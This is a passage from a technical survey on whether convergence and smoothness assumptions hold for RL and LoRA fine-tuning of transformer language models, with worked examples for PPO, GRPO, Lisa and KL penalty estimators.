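The objective is even flatter when the reward requires several things to go right at once. *LongRLVR* (2026) studies questions whose answers depend on several passages in a long document. In its model, the gradient for selecting one passage is at most proportional to p(1 − p) times the probability that the other selections allow this one to affect the reward. If a question needs five passages and the policy selects each independently with probability 0.1, that product is 0.000009. The paper adds a second verifiable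 reward for finding the right passages, so the total reward varies long before the final answer is correct.

A bounded reward doesn't ensure a safe step size either. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) constructs a case in which one text has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. Every update direction favours the correct text over the incorrect ones, yet the success probability falls to zero because the steps are too large. With longer responses, smaller steps are enough to cause this failure. The updates in the example swing from side to side and aren't exact gradients, so it doesn't show that ordinary training fails in this way. But a step size chosen from the reward range alone can be too large, because it ignores the length of the text and the sensitivity of the network.

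## Whether transformer policies meet the assumptions

The smoothness constant of J depends on the reward only through the reward's range R. The rest of the constant depends on how quickly log π and its gradient change with the weights during training. Most convergence proofs for language models assume a finite smoothness constant L without calculating it, although the step size they allow usually depends on it. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, for example, requires a step size of at most 1/L.

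### From log π to a smoothness constant

Let s be the gradient of log π(y|x) in the weights, often called the score, and H its Hessian. Differentiating π twice gives π·(ssᵀ + H), so the Hessian of the expected reward is the average of r(y)·(ssᵀ + H) over the policy's own responses. If ‖s‖ ≤ G and ‖H‖ ≤ M for every response, the expected reward is smooth with constant

L ≤ (R/2)·(G² + M).

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its T tokens. If each token's gradient and Hessian have norms of at most g and m, then G ≤ T·g and M ≤ T·m, and the bound becomes (R/2)·(T²g² + T·m). For a 500-token response, the T² factor is 250,000.

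The square comes from a worst case in which all the token gradients point the same way. On average they don't. Given the text so far, the gradient of the next token's log-probability averages to zero, so the cross terms between tokens cancel, and the average of (s·v)² in any direction v of length 1 is at most T·g². This gives a bound that is linear in the length:

L ≤ (R/2)·T·(g² + m).

For example, suppose each of 500 tokens is A with probability σ(θ), all tokens share the single weight θ, and the reward is 1 if more than half of them are A. Then g is at most 1 and m at most 1/4. The quadratic bound is 125,000 and the linear bound is 312. The largest actual curvature is about 30 and, like the linear bound, grows in proportion to T.

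The KL penalty can make the curvature grow quadratically in T again. It adds β times the average of log(π/π_ref)·(ssᵀ + H) to the curvature, plus a smaller term, and the log-ratio is a sum of T token terms. If each token term is at most 0.1 in absolute value, β times the log-ratio can reach 5 for β = 0.1 and 500 tokens, which is ten times the factor R/2 for a reward between 0 and 1. Quadratic growth does occur in some cases. In the example, if the majority among the first 250 tokens decides whether the last 250 depart from the reference policy, the probability of departing has a curvature proportional to T, and departing adds a penalty proportional to T.

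### No constant holds for all weights

These bounds require g and m to be finite, but neither is finite over all possible transformer weights. An attention layer multiplies each token's hidden vector by a query matrix and a key matrix, takes dot products of the results, and uses a softmax of these scores to set how much each token draws on the others. Multiplying the query matrix by c and dividing the key matrix by c leaves every score, and so the policy, unchanged. But a given change to the key matrix then moves the scores c times as far, so the gradient with respect to the key matrix is c times as large and the curvature c² times as large. Since c can be arbitrarily large, J can't be L-smooth over all weights for any L unless it has no curvature in the key matrix.

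Some models normalise the queries and keys before taking the dot product. Rescaling the query matrix alone then has no effect on the policy, and halving it makes its curvature four times as large, so the curvature grows without limit as the matrix approaches zero. (Implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which caps the growth at a very high level.)

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that dot-product self-attention is not globally Lipschitz in its inputs, meaning that its output can change arbitrarily faster than its input. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, c and −c, and each token's query, key and value equal the token itself. A small change in the first token changes that token's output (2c² + 1)/3 times as much, which is 67 times for c = 10. Normalising the hidden vectors limits c, but not the query, key and value weights.

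A transformer with smooth activation functions has a finite L if its weights stay in a bounded set and away from points where a normalisation divides by zero. A worst-case calculation of L multiplies the bounds for each layer. If each of 32 layers can double the effect of a change, the product is about 4 billion.

The proof that a gradient step improves the objective uses only the curvature between the step's two end points. The smoothness constant therefore has to hold only along the path that training takes, not over the whole set.

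### LoRA multiplies two trained matrices

LoRA keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a low-rank matrix BA to it, the product of two much smaller trained matrices called factors. *Bernoulli-LoRA* (2025) and *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) both point out that a loss that is smooth in the full weights is generally not smooth in the factors.

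Multiplying two parameters is enough to break both smoothness and convexity. Consider the loss ½(w − 1)² with w = b·a. Its curvature is 1 everywhere with respect to w, but b² with respect to a, which has no upper limit. The loss is also not convex in a and b together, because its gradient vanishes at a = b = 0, where the loss is ½ and not its minimum of 0.

LoRA usually starts with B at zero and A random, so let b start at 0 and a at 1. Gradient descent with small steps then ends near a = 1.27 and b = 0.79, and the largest curvature on the way is 2.24. A constant step size of 0.4 works well, even though no step size is safe for all weights.

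In general, the curvature in the factors is at most

L·‖V‖² + ‖∇ℓ‖,

where ‖V‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries of A and B, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss in the full weight matrix. One way to limit this is to assume that the factors stay bounded. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) does so, and assumes smoothness only on bounded sets, to prove that LoRA follows a continuous gradient flow as its step size goes to zero. Another way is to freeze one factor while training the other, as Bernoulli-LoRA and a related method, RAC-LoRA, do. With B frozen, the curvature in A is at most L·‖B‖².

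Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, object that neither approach describes ordinary LoRA, which updates both factors at once and doesn't bound them. They assume only that the loss is bounded below and L-smooth in the full weights. Their step size adapts to the current position:

η_t = min{1, 1/(4√2·L·(‖V_t‖² + ‖∇ℓ_t‖))}.

Each step then lowers the loss by at least η_t/4 times the squared gradient norm in the factors. Summing these decreases shows that the smallest squared gradient norm so far is at most 4Δ/S, where Δ is the initial gap and S is the sum of the step sizes.

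The rate depends on how fast S grows. Mu and Klabjan bound ‖V_t‖² by a multiple of t, so η_t could shrink like 1/t and S could grow only like log T. The resulting rate of 1/log T is so slow that reducing the bound reached after 1,000 steps tenfold takes 10³⁰ steps in total. With bounded factors, they get the usual rate of 1/T.

The same lemma gives a better rate without assuming that the factors are bounded. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total distance the factors travel is at most 2·√(Δ·S), so ‖V_t‖² grows at most in proportion to S. The loss never rises, so ‖∇ℓ_t‖ stays bounded. Each step size is therefore at least 1/(c₁ + c₂·S) for some constants c₁ and c₂, so S grows at least like √T. The squared gradient then shrinks like 1/√T, and reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many steps instead of 10²⁷ times as many.

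Two restrictions limit what the theorem implies for alignment. The proof requires exact gradients, and Mu and Klabjan leave the case of sampled gradients open because it would require a bound on the fourth moment of the noise. They also extend the theorem to several adapted matrices by assuming that the loss is smooth in all of them jointly. The rescaling argument contradicts this assumption if LoRA adapts both the query and the key matrix. The assumption is more plausible when LoRA adapts only one of them.

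### Curvature along actual training paths

Mu and Klabjan also tracked ‖V‖ during training. In logistic regression on image embeddings, it was still growing after 1,000 epochs, and they conclude that convergence is meaningfully slower than 1/T. But ‖V‖ can grow very slowly under a logistic loss. In the one-dimensional version with their step-size rule, ‖V‖² grows like log T, and the bound on the squared gradient is of order (log T)/T, close to the usual rate.

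They also fine-tuned TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the Alpaca instruction dataset with rank-32 LoRA. They initialised the entries of A randomly, with a standard deviation of either 0.001 or 1/32. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, ‖A‖² starts at about 0.07 with the smaller standard deviation and 64 with the larger. Adaptive step sizes made training faster and more stable from the smaller initialisation. From the larger one, ‖V‖ hardly changed relative to its size, so the adaptive step size was nearly constant and had little advantage. Over such a run, LoRA behaves much as if its loss were smooth. This evidence is indirect, because ‖V‖² is only one term in a bound on the curvature, and the training used example answers instead of rewards or preferences.

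Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning explores only a small part of the space. Mu and Klabjan cite work by Aghajanyan and colleagues, who argue that large models have a low "intrinsic dimension", so they can perform well when only a small number of parameters are trained. They also cite a proof by Jang, Lee and Ryu that LoRA has no inferior local minima in the regime where the network is approximately linear in its weights. If alignment training stays in that regime, g and m remain close to their initial values and a moderate L along the path is plausible. J would still not be concave, because the policy would be approximately log-linear for each token, and the earlier example with the texts AA and AB shows that such a policy can get stuck at a local maximum.

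Automatic differentiation software can multiply a Hessian by a vector without storing the Hessian, and repeating this product gives the largest curvature. During reinforcement learning, however, the result depends on which loss is differentiated. Differentiating the common training loss r·log π twice on fixed samples gives only the average of r·H and omits r·ssᵀ, where s and H are the gradient and Hessian of log π. If there are two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and the better one has probability 0.1, the curvature of the expected reward in the logit is +0.072. The incomplete calculation gives −0.009, which wrongly makes the objective look concave. Differentiating r·π/π_old instead, where π_old is a fixed copy of the policy that produced the samples, includes both terms.

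### Curvature that grows with the gradient

Generalised smoothness replaces the fixed constant by a bound that depends on the gradient:

‖∇²f‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁·‖∇f‖.

Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues proposed (L₀, L₁)-smoothness in 2019, after observing that the curvature of a recurrent language model's loss rose with the size of its gradient. The condition bounds the curvature by L₀ plus L₁ times the length of the gradient. It helps explain why developers clip gradients, shortening any that exceed a certain length. Along a step no longer than 1/L₁, the bound grows by a factor of at most e, so short steps remain safe even where the curvature is high.

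With one free logit per response, J satisfies this condition with small constants. Its second derivative in a direction v is

Σ g(y)·(v(y) − v̄)² − β·Var(v),

where g(y) is the component of the gradient for response y, and v̄ and Var(v) are the mean and variance of v under the policy. The components g(y) sum to zero. Expanding the square then shows that the first term is at most 3·‖∇J‖ for a v of length 1, and the second is at most β/2. So L₀ = β/2 and L₁ = 3, however many responses there are and however unlikely the reference policy makes them.

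The ordinary smoothness bound for logits contains log(1/p_min), so it is at least 1,350 for β = 0.1, rewards between 0 and 1, and texts of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The generalised bound is 0.05 + 3·‖∇J‖, so the curvature can be high only where the gradient is large. This allows much longer steps on plateaus. However, the inequality gives no lower bound on the gradient, so the PL constants for logits are still tiny.

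Generalised smoothness also fails in the weights of a transformer. At a stationary point with some curvature in the key matrix, multiplying the query matrix by c and dividing the key matrix by c keeps the gradient at zero, but the curvature grows without limit as c increases, so no choice of L₀ and L₁ can bound it. The same happens in the small LoRA example, where every point with a·b = 1 is optimal and has curvature a² + b².

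*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) bounds the curvature using the variance of the reward. For policies with linear features of length at most X and rewards of 0 or 1, the Hessian of the success probability p on one prompt is at most 4X²·p(1 − p). The paper interprets GRPO's normalisation as a step size matched to this local curvature. The match is only partial, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, not the variance. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the curvature bound falls by a factor of 25, but normalisation increases the step size only by a factor of 5.

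### A smoothness assumption for a whole model

Some proofs assume L-smoothness for a complete language model, such as the one for *Lisa*, Huang and colleagues' defence against harmful fine-tuning. The method alternates between a loss f on safety data and a loss h on the user's data. In each phase it adds the penalty (ρ/2)·‖w − w′‖², where w′ are the weights at the end of the previous phase.

The theorem requires ρ > L, so that the penalty outweighs any downward curvature and each phase has exactly one solution. Its linear convergence rate is best at ρ = 2L when the other constants are fixed. The experiments use ρ = 1 by default and train rank-8 LoRA factors. No finite L exists over all values of these factors, so no ρ satisfies the condition. The proof also assumes that each phase is solved exactly, while the experiments take 100 AdamW steps on safety data and 900 on user data.

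The theorem shows that ∇f(w₁) + ∇h(w₂) approaches zero, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights after the two phases. Huang and colleagues also err in calling the limit a stationary point of f + h, because w₁ and w₂ can stay apart. For example, let f = ½(w − 1)² and h = ½(w + 1)², so that L = 1 and f + h is smallest at w = 0. With ρ = 2, the method settles at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = −0.2. The two gradients cancel, but neither point is stationary for f + h. A larger ρ brings w₁ and w₂ closer together.

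The penalty nevertheless worked in tests on Llama2-7B. When 10% of the user data was harmful, the share of unsafe answers to malicious prompts fell from 49.0% at ρ = 0 to 40.9% at ρ = 1 and 36.3% at ρ = 10. Accuracy on the user's task fell only from 95.4% to 94.5%. The improvement was gradual and showed no sign of a threshold at ρ = L. Huang and colleagues also measured the gradient of f + h at a single set of weights. It approached zero when ρ was large, but without the penalty it dropped at first and then rose again. That agrees with the small example, where a larger ρ brings both end points closer to the true compromise.

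### Convergence theorems for PPO and GRPO

Recent proofs for the two main reinforcement-learning methods also assume L-smoothness. All three theorems in the table leave out the KL penalty in their main analysis.

*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) studies training that reuses each batch of samples. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyses the statistical error of GRPO's gradient. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) includes a convergence rate for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

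| Work | Further assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Döring and colleagues | Score bounded and Lipschitz, small error in the estimated advantages | The smallest squared gradient falls to a noise floor |
| Zhou and colleagues | Bounded score, PL inequality | A bound on the gap to the best policy |
| *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* | Bounded variance | The average squared gradient shrinks like 1/√T |

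PPO draws a batch from the current policy, π_old, and takes several steps on it. It weights each token by the ratio π/π_old and clips this ratio, which means it ignores the token once the ratio moves too far in the favoured direction. The slope drops abruptly to zero at that boundary, so the clipped objective isn't L-smooth for any L. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) splits each update into a smooth part and a distortion weighted by the probability of clipping. Döring and colleagues also treat clipping as an error in the gradient of a smooth objective, but they simplify it by ignoring a token whenever its ratio leaves the permitted range in either direction.

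After the first step on a batch, the samples no longer come from the current policy. A token's ratio corrects for the change in that token's probability, but not for the change in the probability of the text before it. Suppose a text gets a reward of 1 only if its first token is A and its second is B, and each has probability 0.5 in the batch. Once training has raised both probabilities to 0.6, the true derivative of the expected reward with respect to B's probability is 0.6, but the estimate from the old batch is still 0.5. Multiplying by the ratios of all earlier tokens would remove this bias but make the estimate extremely noisy. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product of their ratios is about 145.

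Döring and colleagues prove that the bias is at most proportional to the distance from the weights that produced the batch. For exact gradients, C batches, K steps per batch and a step size η below 1/L, the smallest squared gradient is at most

2Δ/(η·C·K) + η²·(K − 1)(2K − 1)·E²/6,

where Δ is the initial gap and E combines the constants for the bias. Going from one step per batch to four cuts the first term to a quarter and adds 3.5·η²·E². Reusing samples therefore helps if the step size is far below 1/L, which is likely when nobody knows L. But with the best step size and number of steps, the bound for reuse shrinks like C^(−2/3), while plain gradient ascent with a step size of 1/L achieves 1/C. With enough batches, plain ascent has the better guarantee.

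With sampled gradients, the theorem's bound has a floor of 12·T²·g²·δ², where δ is the systematic error in the estimated advantages (how much better each token is than the policy's average choice). For T = 500 tokens, g = 1 and δ = 0.01, this floor is 300. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and arrives at the end, the squared gradient of the expected reward already can't exceed 125, so the theorem adds nothing to this limit. To bring the floor below 1, δ must be under 0.0006. The proof also assumes that the score is bounded for all weights, which is false because the query and key matrices can be rescaled. Döring and colleagues say that the constants are "huge" and that the theorem offers structural understanding rather than direct practical insight.

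**Unbiased gradients.** Zhou and colleagues show that if GRPO subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other responses in the group, the gradient estimate is the average over all pairs of

½·(s_i − s_j)·(r_i − r_j).

This estimate is unbiased if the samples are fresh. Using the mean of the whole group, including the response itself, multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G, where G is now the group size, without changing its direction. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* proves a similar alignment up to a positive factor α. Its rate holds for a step size of 1/√T and requires T ≥ (L·α)². For L = 1,000 and α = 7/8, T must be at least about 766,000 steps.

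Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the objective, as the section on reward models showed for large groups, but it need not bias the steps. For 0/1 rewards, a success probability p and a group of any size, the expected normalised gradient for one prompt is

∇p · E[√(k(1 − k))] / (p(1 − p)),

where k is the share of correct answers in the group. This is a positive multiple of ∇p that depends only on p and the group size, so the steps are unbiased for the changed objective. A theorem can cover this objective if its proof starts from it instead of from p. With graded rewards, however, normalisation can also change the direction of the gradient for a single prompt.

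Zhou and colleagues prove that GRPO performs asymptotically as well as an ideal algorithm that knows the policy's true average reward on each prompt. They also derive an optimal group size that doesn't depend on the number of training steps. Their bound on the gap assumes the PL inequality with a single constant μ. They justify this assumption by noting that it is weaker than strong concavity, and give the example −θ₁², which has many optima. That function is unbounded below, so it can't be the expected value of the bounded reward they also assume.

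For a softmax policy that chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer and succeeds with probability p, μ can be at most p²(1 − p)/2. No positive μ therefore works for all p, and a prompt with p = 0.001 limits μ to 5·10⁻⁷. One of the theorem's two step-size schedules starts above 1/(2μ), so its first step size for this prompt is more than a million. Zhou and colleagues extend part of their theory to normalisation, reused samples and the KL penalty. For this setting they bound the gradient error and prove consistency of the parameters, but they do not prove a rate for the gap.

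The theorems are about plain gradient steps, and their proofs rely on these steps becoming shorter as the gradient shrinks. Developers usually train with Adam, which divides each weight's averaged gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size. The update therefore points in a different direction from the gradient, even if the gradient is unbiased, and its length depends mainly on the learning rate. With 7 billion weights and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, one step can move the model by about 0.08 in Euclidean distance, whether the gradients are large or small.

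### Which KL divergence the training gradient belongs to

The KL penalty adds another difficulty, because an accurate estimate of the divergence can still have the wrong gradient. Programs estimate the penalty from sampled responses and often differentiate the estimate while holding the samples fixed, which omits the effect of the weights on which responses the policy generates. The table assumes whole responses drawn from the current policy, with u = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x).

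| Penalty on each sample | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −log u, differentiated directly | KL(π‖π_ref) | Zero |
| ½·(log u)², differentiated directly | Not a KL divergence | Gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) |
| u − 1 − log u, differentiated directly | KL(π‖π_ref) | Gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) |
| −log u, subtracted from the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | Gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) |

*DeepSeekMath*, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, applies the estimate in the third row to each token in its loss. The estimate's value is unbiased for the standard penalty, but for a single decision its gradient is that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction. For longer texts, the gradient matches neither direction exactly, because the current policy generates the earlier tokens and the calculation ignores how the weights affect them.

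This changes the target policy. In the two-response example from the section on logits, the Gibbs policy gives the worse response with probability 0.000045. With the gradient from the third row, training settles at 0.048, about a thousand times as high. The curvature in the logit there is −0.045, about 10,000 times as large in magnitude as at the Gibbs policy, so the final stage of training is much faster. As with Tsallis policies, the conditioning is better because the target is easier to reach.

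The third estimate can also violate the bounded-variance assumption. If the reference policy assigns a token a probability of 0.5 and training lowers it to 10⁻⁶, then u is 500,000 whenever that token appears, and the average of u² is at least 250,000. A proof therefore needs a lower limit on the policy's probabilities, which a softmax over unbounded logits doesn't provide. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward avoids this problem, because the square of a logarithm grows far more slowly than u² as the probability falls.
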